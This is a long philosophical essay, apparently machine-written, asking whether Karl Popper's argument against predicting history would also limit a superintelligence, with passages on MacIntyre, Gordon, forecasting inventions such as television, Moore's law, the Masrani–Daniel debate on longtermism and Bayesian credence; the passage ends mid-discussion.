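# Does Popper's argument against predicting history apply to a superintelligence?

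## What did Popper argue, and what does it leave predictable?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a Viennese philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics. He is best known for holding that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In his political writing, he mainly attacked the belief that history follows a course that science can work out in advance. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes what people do and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He thought this applied to calculating machines as much as to human scientists. Whether he was right about machines matters much more if somebody builds a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including forecasting.

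### What Popper meant by historicism

Popper defined "historicism" in *Tarihselciliğin Sefaleti* (2017), the Turkish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, as an approach to the social sciences that takes historical prediction as their main aim and expects to achieve it by uncovering the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath the evolution of history. Historians generally use the word for a cautious, interpretive way of reading the past. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) coupled historicism with the political doctrine that once social scientists have predicted what is coming, the politician's job is to ease its arrival, or in Marx's word to lessen its "birthpangs". Behind both doctrines he saw the old idea that human history has a plot, which someone clever enough could work out.

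Popper found historicists as far back as Heraclitus and Hesiod. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, counts Plato, Vico, Comte, Hegel, Marx, Mill, Spengler and Toynbee as the main ones. The most important was Marx, who wrote in the preface to *Capital* that he meant to lay bare "the economic law of motion of modern society". Popper took this aim literally. On McDonough's account of the theory, class conflict drives every society from feudalism through capitalism to socialism and then communism. No society can skip a stage, and the socialist revolution should come first where capitalism is most advanced, which in Marx's day meant England. It came first in Russia instead, but later Marxists remained confident that they could predict history. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought prediction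 was as possible in social science as in natural science, except that Marxists did not know the speed of social processes and so could predict the direction of events but not their dates.

Some dispute whether Marx fits this description. Mises Wire sets out the objection that he pointed to tendencies and never called them inevitable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* cites a 1980 reply by Hudelson, who denied that Marx held many of the views Popper attributed to historicists. Popper had partly guarded against this objection. He made the historicist position as strong as he could, adding arguments that, as far as he knew, no historicist had used, and he chose an unfamiliar label so that readers would not argue over who deserved it. If the objectors are right, Popper misjudged Marx, but his argument against anyone who does claim to predict history has to be judged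 separately.

Popper developed that case over many years. He was briefly a Marxist in 1919, and he traced his thesis to the winter of that year. Early in 1936 he read a paper called "The Poverty of Historicism" at a friend's house in Brussels, and soon afterwards he gave a similar one at Friedrich Hayek's seminar in London. The title plays on Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*. A philosophical journal rejected the work, but *Economica* published it in three parts in 1944 and 1945, and the English book followed in 1957.

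Popper strengthened his claim between the articles and the book. In the 1957 preface he wrote that he had so far tried to show only that historicism was a poor and fruitless method, and had not refuted it. He said he could now refute it on purely logical grounds. He had first tried out the refutation in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, but was no longer satisfied with that version. He referred readers to a fuller treatment, which did not appear until 1982, in *The Open Universe*, and summarized the argument in the preface in five statements.

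### The five statements

Slightly reworded, they run as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science of history that corresponds to theoretical physics and could serve as a basis for historical prediction.
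5. Therefore historicists have misconceived their fundamental aim, and historicism collapses.

Statements 1 and 2 are Popper's premises. He inferred statement 3 from both together, 4 from 3, and 5 from 4.

Few people would contest statement 1. McDonough gives the example of antibiotics, which changed the course of history in ways nobody had foreseen. In a bracketed remark aimed at Marxists, Popper added that even those who regard ideas as by-products of material developments must accept the statement. A Marxist can hold that economic conditions produced the steam engine and still grant that the engine changed what happened next.

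Popper knew that statement 2 was the decisive one. He found it convincing because anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it, but he admitted that this was not a proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He extended this to predictors of any complexity, including whole "societies" of interacting predictors, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge. He also conceded that readers might accept the logic of such a formal argument and still think it had no real importance.

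The step from the premises to statement 3 is harder than it looks. McDonough illustrates it with the English economist Thomas Malthus, who used the knowledge of his time. He saw finite resources and a growing population, and concluded that mass starvation would soon become inevitable. It did not come, because people learned to produce more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus could not have included that later knowledge in his calculation. So a forecaster may reason correctly from everything that anyone knows and still be wrong, because people keep learning after the forecast is published.

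The example illustrates the inference but doesn't prove it. Malthus's failure to foresee modern farming doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen it, and a more cautious forecaster might have allowed for some improvement in farming without knowing what it would be. Malthus was also right that people will starve if population keeps outgrowing the food supply and nobody finds a way to grow more food or have fewer children. His mistake was to predict starvation unconditionally, treating the state of farming as fixed.

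The logic also has a gap, because we may be able to predict something about an outcome even when we cannot predict a strong influence on it. A farmer cannot predict next summer's weather, which strongly influences his harvest, but if he has two years' grain in the barn he can predict quite safely that his family will eat. Statement 3 follows in full only for outcomes that depend on what people discover. McDonough also finds the wording loose, since statement 1 is about "human knowledge" and statement 2 only about scientific knowledge. He uses the difference to exempt Oswald Spengler, author of *The Decline of the West*, whose claims about the fate of civilizations rested on intuition, not science. For forecasters who do rely on science, the difference matters little, because scientific knowledge is plainly part of the human knowledge that changes history.

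The rest of the argument follows quickly from statement 3. A theory of history good enough to predict from would make possible the predictions that statement 3 rules out. Popper defined historicism by its aim of predicting history, so the approach fails if that aim is out of reach. Statement 4 excludes only a theory that could support predictions of history as a whole. Popper did not deny that societies show regularities, and his argument did not require him to.

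### Conditional prediction and prophecy

Straight after the five statements, Popper wrote that he had not ruled out every kind of social prediction, and that economists could still test their theories by predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. This relies on a distinction between scientific prediction and "unconditional historical prophecies", which he drew most fully in *Conjectures and Refutations*.

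Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if this happens, that will happen." A physicist can say under what conditions a boiler will explode. An economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes the sellers. To forecast unconditionally that the explosion or the black market will happen, somebody has to add the factual claim that the conditions hold.

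Popper thought that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses had misled people for centuries into thinking that a better scientist could predict a revolution. He argued that long-range forecasts of this kind work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The solar system qualifies because empty space shields it from outside disturbance and its motions repeat, so the conditions that hold today will still hold when the eclipse is due. In a society, conditions change in the meantime, partly because of new knowledge.

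This point about eclipses does not depend on the five statements, and it sets a weaker limit on prediction. Isolation and repetition are matters of degree, so a forecaster with better data and models might make up for some of what society lacks in both. Better data and models would not overcome statement 2, if it is true, because the missing information does not yet exist anywhere.

Conditional predictions are often short-range in practice, but they need not be short-range or modest. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that a precisely specified set of tax cuts in the United States, starting from the conditions of January 2016, would bring growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next twelve months, "barring catastrophes". He would trust such a forecast for a few years, but not for ten, and certainly not for fifty. The longer the period, the more events the exception for catastrophes has to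 cover, including discoveries.

Popper's argument has another limit, which is easier to overlook. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes a passage in which he says that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only as far as new knowledge can affect them. The "cannot" in statement 3 is therefore a matter of degree. Everyone who will be seventy in 2060 is alive today, so a statistician can use death rates and migration to estimate how many seventy-year-olds a country will have that year. A new treatment for heart disease would raise the number somewhat, while one that halted ageing would make the estimate of how many of them lived to a hundred and fifty badly wrong. Nobody can include either treatment in the calculation now.

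Quantitative historical research can work within these limits. Naimisha Forest mentions cliodynamics, the study of historical change through mathematical models, which the scientist Peter Turchin and others pursue. Turchin tests his models' predictions against historical data to find out which models are right. He too distinguishes this from prophecy, and his example of prophecy is the claim that life on Earth would end in 2012.

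But the same concession gives the historicist a possible reply. Bukharin's claim to know the direction of history but not its dates could be defended by arguing that inventions speed history up or slow it down without changing its destination. Popper would have to answer that discoveries can also change the destination, as the case of Malthus suggests they sometimes do. A determined Malthusian could still insist that better farming only postponed the famine. But if a forecast has no date and no delay counts against it, people can't learn from it what will happen, and by Popper's own standard it is no longer science.

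### Three different tasks

Somebody who asks whether a superintelligence could escape Popper's argument may have any of three tasks in mind.

- Forecasting discoveries, which means predicting what theories and techniques will arrive, and perhaps when. Statement 2 concerns this task.
- Forecasting events, which means predicting what will happen to a society: its wars, its prices, its form of government. Statement 3 concerns this one, and so does the exception that Popper made for conditional predictions.
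- Steering, which means acting on a society to bring about a chosen outcome, with or without a forecast of the path. None of the five statements is about steering.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A forecaster who knew that a cheap malaria vaccine would exist in ten years would still not know whether governments would pay for it or parents accept it. The statistician with the seventy-year-olds forecasts an event fairly well without forecasting any discoveries. A central bank can often hold inflation near its target by correcting its mistakes as they show up, without knowing what the economy will look like in twenty years. Historicists thought steering required forecasting events, because a politician had to know where history was going before he could act sensibly. Popper thought a reformer could do without that knowledge if he took small steps and checked the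 results.

If people let an AI system direct their society, one reason may be that they expect it to see further ahead than any government has. If the inability to predict future discoveries is only a human weakness, a strong enough system might justify that trust, and people would have less reason to keep the power to overrule its plans. But if the same limit applies to any predictor that is part of the society it predicts, the system will make or encounter discoveries it did not foresee, and somebody will need to be able to change the plan when that happens.

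## Is it contradictory to know now what will be discovered later?

Popper's short argument for statement 2, from his 1957 preface, is that if human knowledge grows at all, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a chemist in 1900 claims to know what chemists will discover in 1930. If she does know it, it is already known in 1900 and can't be discovered in 1930. If she doesn't know it, she can't predict it. Popper thought this held for strictly logical reasons, so a cleverer chemist would do no better.

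### The invention of the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) through a story he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. To predict an invention you have to say what it is, which in this case amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre thought the same held outside science and technology, and that nobody could have predicted Greek tragedy, or Luther's doctrine of justification by faith, without already having the idea.

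MacIntyre limited the claim to "radically new" concepts because people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. Jules Verne wrote about them, and the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre argued that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so a flying machine is a new concept but not a radically new one. He added that Verne had only foretold aircraft, as legend says the English prophetess Mother Shipton did in the sixteenth century, while his own argument concerned prediction on rational grounds.

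The restriction makes his claim safer but much narrower. Aircraft changed war and trade more than most radically new ideas have, yet on MacIntyre's account the short argument does not rule out predicting them. It is also hard to say which concepts are radically new. Someone who had watched a heavy stone move on rolling logs might have conceived of the wheel by combining things he already knew, much as Verne did with aircraft. The wheel would then be a poor example of what MacIntyre meant.

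*The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, a post on a University of Turku research blog, gives a better example. To predict in 1901 that somebody would formulate the general theory of relativity, a physicist would have needed Einstein's field equations to say what the theory was. But if he had the equations, the theory would already have been formulated. He could still have made a vaguer prediction. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, so he had some reason to expect that somebody would have to correct either the theory or the list of planets.

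Another post on the same blog, *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, distinguishes the wheel argument, in which the forecaster lacks a concept, from one in which he lacks grounds for belief. It cites the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro for a similar argument. Suppose a theory implies a fact that nobody has discovered. If we do not already believe the fact, we cannot have enough reason to believe the theory, because anyone who had enough reason would believe what follows from it. Once somebody discovers the fact, it supports the theory, but by then it is too late to predict the discovery.

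This second argument is weaker than the one about the wheel. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and the irregular motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He had excellent grounds for Newton's theory before anyone identified the planet. Admirers said he had discovered Neptune with the point of his pen. This fits Popper's argument well, because they treated a full and well-founded prediction as the discovery itself. But in 1859 Le Verrier used the same reasoning to infer another unknown planet from Mercury's orbit, and that planet does not exist. Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without it.

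So a forecaster can describe a discovery completely without having made it, because he may not have good enough grounds to tell whether his description is right. The short argument rules out *knowing* the full content in advance, but not guessing it. Popper could hardly dismiss guesses, since he held that every scientific theory is a guess that has so far survived its tests.

### Gordon's exam

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, accepts that nobody has future knowledge now but denies that anything important follows. He takes Popper's "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can have any of it now. This definition leaves open how much future knowledge there will be. Somebody today could, without contradiction, correctly predict everything that scientists will accept in 2100, and his predictions would not count as future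 knowledge. Samuel Brittan, an admirer of Popper, read him the same way. In a review that Routledge quotes to advertise Popper's book, Brittan praised him for seeing that forecasters lack "by definition" the new knowledge they would need.

Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the right answers to some of the questions on a multiple-choice exam, because you can't know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't support his warning, because a student could still know every answer.

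This is a fair objection to Popper's claim to have shown, for strictly logical reasons, that history is unpredictable. It is less damaging to the argument itself, which applies only if there is such a thing as growing knowledge. Popper needed a fact to go with the logic, and so does the professor. Suppose the professor adds that no student has got full marks in thirty years. That wouldn't prove anything, but it would give his students good reason to revise. Popper can appeal to a similar record, because people in every recent century have learned things that nobody expected. Gordon grants this and says he would bet that things we don't know now will influence history. He is right that the conclusion is not a truth of logic, but that does little to help a historicist unless he can give some reason to think that the surprises are about to stop.

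Predicting a discovery is in one respect harder than taking a multiple-choice exam, where the right answer is printed among the wrong ones and a student who knows nothing can still pick it by luck. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that scientists add possibilities that nobody had listed, instead of choosing from an existing list. Often the question is new as well. The ancients who made swords did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they could not have wondered about it, because they had neither concept. If told the half-life of californium, they would not have understood it.

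In another respect, the exam example understates what a forecaster can do. The professor has the answers, so he can predict in full what his students will learn when they get their papers back. By writing "we," Popper treats the forecaster and the discoverers as the same people, but a contradiction arises only if the same people both have the knowledge and lack it. A planner that already knew what humans were still trying to discover would be in the professor's position.

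MacIntyre had another argument that, if it worked, would avoid Gordon's objection, because it rests on a theorem rather than a definition. He imagined a computer program that takes in the present state of mathematics, its history and the talents of living mathematicians, and names some formulas that somebody will prove within the next ten years. He thought such a program was logically impossible. It would have to pick out formulas that are provable but not yet proved, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it has a proof.

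But Church's theorem concerns procedures that give a correct answer for *every* formula, and MacIntyre required his program to name only some. A program that works through possible proofs in order, and prints a formula whenever it finds a proof of it, contradicts no theorem. It has also found the proofs, so it has already made the discoveries it prints, as Popper would expect. A different program might forecast that a research group will soon finish a proof because the group has proved nine of the ten steps it needs. That forecast could be wrong, since the last step might take fifty years, but the program can make it without having the missing proof.

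### Five things to forecast about a discovery

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster invented the wheel by describing it. Without inventing anything, he could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. A forecaster might try to say any of five things about a discovery: that it will come, when, what kind of thing it will be, what effects it will have, and what its full content is, in enough detail for somebody to use it.

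Gordon notes that Popper's critics often cite television, which people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a television set. He doesn't pursue the case because he thinks he can refute the argument more directly. It deserves more attention because forecasters attempted nearly all of the five.

By 1908 it was reasonable to expect that television would come. Engineers could already send still photographs by wire, and in 1884 the German inventor Paul Nipkow had patented a spinning disc that broke a scene into lines. Many people wanted television, and no known law of physics ruled it out. Rescher, who is otherwise pessimistic about forecasting science, agrees that predicting that a certain discovery will be made poses no inherent problem. Such forecasts can be useful even when the result could go either way. The *Unpredicatibility* post points out that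 people who pay for expensive fusion experiments do not know whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they expect the experiments to be good enough to tell them.

Predicting when a device will be invented cannot amount to inventing it, because nobody can learn from a date how the device works. The French illustrator Albert Robida put a home screen called the telephonoscope into an 1883 novel set in 1952. That was a good guess at when ordinary homes would have television, though surely a lucky one. Engineers had no better way of fixing the year, because it depended on when somebody would solve problems that they could not yet solve. Dates are hard to get right because there is too little evidence to go on.

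People can sometimes predict what kind of device will succeed decades in advance. In 1908 the Scottish engineer Alan Campbell Swinton wrote to *Nature* that the way to achieve "distant electric vision" was probably to use beams of cathode rays at both ends, one to scan the scene and one to draw the picture. He had physical reasons for this view, but others kept building mechanical systems with spinning parts for more than twenty years. When the BBC opened its regular service in 1936, it tried an electronic system alongside one that still relied on mechanical scanning, and dropped the mechanical one within months.

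Some forecasts concern the effects of an invention. Robida's characters watch plays and see reports of a distant war without leaving home. He was writing satire, and MacIntyre would call this foretelling, but someone could have argued seriously for the same forecast. Visitors to the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881 had queued to hear the opera by telephone, and people who enjoy hearing an opera from a distance will probably want to see it too. Such a forecast depends on what the device does for people, and hardly at all on how it works.

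Campbell Swinton admitted that perhaps no known effect of light on electricity was strong enough for his transmitter, and that everything depended on finding a suitable one. Part of the answer, which engineers worked out in the 1920s and early 1930s, was a light-sensitive plate that stores electric charge at each point between passes of the beam, so that it wastes much less light. If Campbell Swinton had been able to state the full content of this discovery in 1908, with the details of a working plate and good reason to believe in it, he would have invented the electronic television camera then.

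So a forecaster contradicts himself only if he claims to predict the full content. He may fail to predict the other four for lack of evidence, but trying to is not contradictory. Rescher describes a trade-off in all such forecasts, which is that the more detail a forecaster gives, the less sure he can be. He may think a tree is about 25 feet tall, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain only that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. In 1908, a forecast of television fell somewhere in the middle of such a scale, and a forecaster could choose how much certainty to give up for more detail.

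Television is an easy case, however, because people were looking for it. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he happened to inoculate some birds with a weak culture. They fell ill, recovered, and stayed healthy when he later gave them a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. Nobody had planned this experiment, so nobody watching his laboratory had much reason to forecast the general method of making vaccines that it led to. Rescher, who tells the story, also thinks that the most important innovations tend to be the least predictable, partly because being unexpected helps make an innovation important.

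A forecaster who lacks the relevant concepts can also make only very vague forecasts. Aristotle could not have forecast that somebody would measure the half-life of an element. He could have forecast that people would one day know more about what metals are made of, which is true but of little practical use. A forecaster can nearly always find a description vague enough to use, but it may be too vague to help him.

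### When the content of a discovery matters to history

Popper needed more than this for statement 3, that nobody can predict the course of history. If only the full content of a discovery is impossible to know in advance, his conclusion covers only events that depend on that full content. The right question to put to Popper is what type of future knowledge a prediction depends on. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, refers to a 1975 paper in which Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger asked this question to defend prediction in the social sciences.

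It can be stated a little more exactly. Let *K* be the kind of discovery that a forecaster expects, *C* its full content and *O* the outcome he wants to predict. He loses nothing by not knowing *C* if

P(*O* | *K*, *C*) = P(*O* | *K*),

which means that once he knows the kind of discovery, learning its details would not change the probability of the outcome. The closer the two sides are, the less Popper's argument matters to him.

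McDonough's example of an unforeseen discovery is antibiotics. In 1910 doctors began to use Salvarsan, a drug that attacked the microbe behind syphilis without killing the patient. After that it was reasonable to expect drugs against other infections, and fewer deaths from infected wounds among soldiers once doctors had them. That forecast depended little on whether the drugs came from a dye works or, like penicillin, from a mould. Malthus could have made a correct forecast with even less information. He needed to know only that farmers would raise their yields faster than the population grew, not how they would do it.

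With nuclear energy, by contrast, foreseeing the kind of discovery was far from enough to foresee its political effects, because the details determined who could use it and at what cost. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs decades before anyone could build one. Rescher reports that Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied in effect that there was probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Soddy was right about the kind of discovery and its most frightening effect, so a forecaster who trusted him would have known something very important, but not who would have the bombs. That depended on details physicists learned only later, above all that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that at first only a few governments could manage it. If a bomb had needed only common materials, the politics of the next fifty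 years would have been very different.

Popper has a good reply to anyone who relies on the easier cases. To use the equation, a forecaster has to know that the details won't matter before he has seen them. Sometimes he can know this, as with the prediction that people will have to eat whatever anyone discovers about farming. But in 1930 nobody could have listed the facts about uranium that would turn out to matter to diplomats. This reply doesn't fully restore statement 3, but it puts the burden on the forecaster to explain why no discovery, whether of a kind he expects or not, would upset his prediction.

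Gordon thinks a Marxist can meet that burden. He argues that even if nobody can know every important future development, somebody may know a few, and one of those might be that capitalism is doomed, though he doesn't believe it is. He says there is an obvious Popperian answer and leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably the answer is that somebody may discover a way to save capitalism, so nobody can know that it is doomed. As a point of logic this does fail, because the mere possibility of an upset counts against every forecast. Even astronomers cannot strictly rule out that a passing star will disrupt next year's eclipses. Popper needs an upset to be reasonably likely. With economic systems it surely is, because people living under a failing system have every reason to look for remedies, and they have found some before.

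A Marxist might instead make an exception for abnormal events. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose version of Marx's theory Macdonald discusses, held that societies tend to develop their productive forces, roughly their tools, materials and skills. A meteor that wiped out humanity would not refute him, since his theory is about normal conditions. But it would be odd to count inventions as abnormal, because the growth of technical knowledge is a large part of what his theory is about. A better defence is that his claim is modest. He forecasts that people will become able to produce more but does not say how, so he does not need to know the content of future discoveries, which Popper showed to be out of reach. But much less follows from such a modest forecast. It leaves open whether people will produce more under socialism, whose arrival historicists wanted to predict.

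Historicists wanted to predict the future because they meant to act on their predictions. Alan Donagan, in a 1974 essay that Macdonald quotes, thought that Popper disagreed most passionately with historicists about what their doctrine implied for practice. A revolutionary who asks people to suffer now for a society that is bound to come needs to be right about what that society will be like. A forecast that describes only the general kind of society may be true and still be a poor reason to put people through a revolution.

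Alexander Rosenberg, who wrote in 1993 on scientific innovation and the limits of social prediction, had another reason to care about prediction. He agreed with the logical positivists that new claims to scientific knowledge have to pass tests of predictive success. If they do, and if innovation limits what social scientists can predict, then innovation also limits what they can know. Peter Urbach concluded in a 1978 article that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and he returned to the subject in 1985 to sort the good arguments from the bad.

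Eerik Lagerspetz joined the debate in 2004, after these writers and Anthony O'Hear, who wrote a book on Popper. He reconstructed the argument from the growth of knowledge and defended it against some of its critics, but claimed that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. Statement 1 shows how this could be true. It applies to the future only if it means that knowledge will keep growing and changing what people do. That is a general claim about the direction of history, and Popper had no more of a logical guarantee for it than Marx had for his.

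The charge does little harm to Popper's argument if he makes his conclusion conditional. As long as people keep learning things that matter, nobody can predict the events that depend on the details of what they learn. He knew the condition could fail, since he described in *The Poverty of Historicism* how a government might stop science by closing laboratories and suppressing journals. The future would be easier to predict under such a government, and his argument doesn't imply otherwise.

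## Can trends and probabilities forecast the growth of knowledge?

A forecaster may accept that he can't know the content of future discoveries but point out that discoveries have come steadily. For about fifty years, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law after Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel. Companies planned products around it without knowing which inventions would keep it going. If knowledge grows along similar curves, perhaps a forecaster can extend them without knowing what each discovery will be. Popper published an answer to this kind of forecast before the first microchip was made.

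### Laws and trends

For Popper, a law applies everywhere and at all times, while a trend is only something that has happened in a particular place and period. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, a blog post built around extracts from *The Poverty of Historicism*, reproduces his example of a thread that breaks when somebody hangs a two-pound weight on it. To explain the break, we need a law that every thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound. We also need what Popper called initial conditions, that this thread had that structure and that the weight was two pounds. The law alone does not predict that any thread will ever break.

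People easily overlook the conditions behind a trend. Popper's example was Marx's claim that the means of production, such as factories and machines, tend to accumulate. Popper didn't deny that this had happened, but he doubted it would continue in a country whose population was shrinking fast. He accepted that trends are real and that we can sometimes explain them, but held that they last only as long as their conditions do. He thought historicists treated trends as laws because they could not imagine circumstances in which their favourite trend would end.

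Moore's law is a trend in this sense, despite its name. It lasted because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller, because customers kept paying for the results, and because a transistor was much bigger than an atom. The third condition was bound to fail eventually, and anyone could have seen that in 1970. Predicting when engineers would run out of ideas was much harder, because that depended on ideas they hadn't had yet.

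Popper also thought that nobody could discover a law of historical development, because scientists have to test a law on new instances and human history happens only once. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, even carefully, can't know that it will turn into a butterfly. This is less of an obstacle with technologies, because there are many of them. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected the past costs of 53 technologies. They extended each trend from various past dates to forecast later costs, then measured the errors and how they grew with time. A forecaster who knows this record can say how much to trust a trend, which Marx could not. But the record covers only technologies that already had a price, and nobody could have predicted electric light by extending the trend in the cost of candles.

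### Are AI forecasts like climate forecasts?

Late in 2020 Vaden Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism*, used Popper's argument against a more recent group of forecasters, the longtermists. They hold that our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future, and many of them conclude that people should work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the comments that Masrani's argument would rule out too much.

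Daniel's main example was climate policy. Between now and 2100 people will learn a great deal about batteries, carbon capture and how to live in a hotter world, which is the sort of knowledge Popper said nobody could predict. Yet hardly anyone thinks governments should do nothing about the climate for that reason. If governments can base plans on conditional predictions about emissions, Daniel argued, then longtermists can do the same with conditional predictions about computing, such as what computing power equal to a brain's would cost if Moore's law continued. He conceded that AI was harder to forecast than the climate, but he thought the difference was only one of degree.

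In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), Masrani argued that climate forecasts and AI forecasts differ in kind, because climate scientists rely on laws and AI forecasters on trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work the same way then. Climate scientists know that carbon dioxide traps heat and that warmer air can hold more water vapour, and both will still be true in 2100. No similar law guarantees that computers will keep improving. The past trend does not guarantee it either, just as a child who grows from one foot tall at age one to two feet at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

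Masrani is right about one kind of climate forecast, which estimates how much the planet will warm *given* a certain amount of carbon dioxide. Physicists can work out much of the answer from laws that no discovery about batteries will change. AI researchers have no comparable law that connects computing power to, say, the ability to run a company. They have found regular relations, which some people call "scaling laws", between the computing power used in training and a model's errors in predicting text, but Popper would have wanted to know under what conditions they hold.

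But people also want to know how warm it will actually be in 2100. Physics alone isn't enough to predict that, because it depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on politics and inventions. Daniel himself said that knowing how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause was not much use without knowing the state of fusion power or of relations between the United States and China in 2050. For this unconditional forecast, the climate scientist and the AI forecaster are in much the same position. A 2008 survey cited in Masrani's own appendix supports Daniel here. In it, 94 percent of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19 percent thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

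There is also a problem with Masrani's slogan that trends stop and laws don't. By Popper's own account of the thread, predictions from a law require initial conditions, and those can change too. Masrani admits in a footnote that his prediction about the comet assumes no asteroid will hit it, which astronomers can safely assume because space is nearly empty. So the comet and the computer chip differ largely in how safely we can assume that the conditions will last, which is a matter of degree. But the trend in chips also depends on people continuing to make discoveries, and that does set it apart from the comet.

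Knowing that trends stop doesn't tell us when they will. Someone who expects a trend to end next year is also making a forecast, and it may be worse than one that extends the trend. For many years the International Energy Agency's main projections showed annual solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. Masrani accepts some extrapolation and warns only against carrying it arbitrarily far, so he and Daniel disagree less than they seem to.

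Masrani's harshest criticism was of the six scenarios that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in their case for strong longtermism, gave for how many people might live in the future. The lowest figure was 10^14, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and the highest was 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Masrani called this the same mistake six times over. That isn't quite fair, because Greaves and MacAskill multiplied a length of time by a number of lives per century rather than extending a trend. A better objection is that the highest estimate is 10^31 times the lowest, so the estimates mostly reflect how little anyone knows about the size of the future population.

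*The Poverty of Historicism* also distinguishes prophecies from technological predictions. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, which people can use only to prepare. A statement that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if it has concrete buttresses on its north side is a technological prediction, which people can use to build a shelter. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, in a "border zone" between the two. It does so because people regard the Singularity both as something human ingenuity will produce and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. Many writers also treat the Singularity as the inevitable result of broader patterns in history, which is what Popper objected to.

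This seems right, and it explains why Masrani and Daniel could both find examples to support their views. A researcher who says that a model will make fewer errors if her company trains it on ten times as much data is like the engineer. Someone who says that superintelligence will arrive by 2045 whatever anybody does is more like the typhoon forecaster, but without evidence comparable to satellite pictures. Most serious forecasts of AI fall between the two. They are only as reliable as their assumptions that companies will keep investing, researchers will keep having ideas and governments won't stop them.

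### What a reasoner can expect to learn

Daniel had also complained that Popper's argument might hold only for some technical sense of "predict", because in everyday life we make do with probabilities. Another commenter gave the example that before you toss a coin, you can say there is an even chance that in a minute you will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that you will know something, not what you will know. Somebody then pointed out that you would expect to know the result whatever the odds were, so by giving odds you do say something about what you will know.

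That is correct, and probability theory allows us to be more exact. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A reasoner is *coherent* if its credences obey the rules of probability. Suppose a coherent reasoner is going to find out whether some evidence *E* is true, and has a credence in a hypothesis *H*. Then

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

If the reasoner will respond to the evidence as it now thinks it should, then P(*H* | *E*) will be its credence in *H* if *E* turns out true, and P(*H* | not *E*) will be its credence in *H* if *E* turns out false. So its present credence in *H* equals the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

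Take a doctor whose credence that a new drug works is 0.6. She will see the results of a trial tomorrow. If they are good, her credence will rise to 0.9, and if they are bad, it will fall to 0.3. She thinks the two are equally likely. The average is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6,

which is what she believes today. She is certain to change her mind by 0.3, but she can't say in which direction. If she thought good results were twice as likely as bad ones, the average would be 0.7, and she ought to believe 0.7 already, without waiting for the trial.

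Her credence can sometimes be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose it has a 0.8 probability of rising to 0.7 and a 0.2 probability of falling to 0.2. The average is still 0.6, her current credence, because the less likely fall would be four times as large as the rise. The rule also assumes that she trusts herself to reason properly tomorrow. If she expects to be drunk when she reads the results, she needn't adjust her beliefs today to match the ones she expects to have then.

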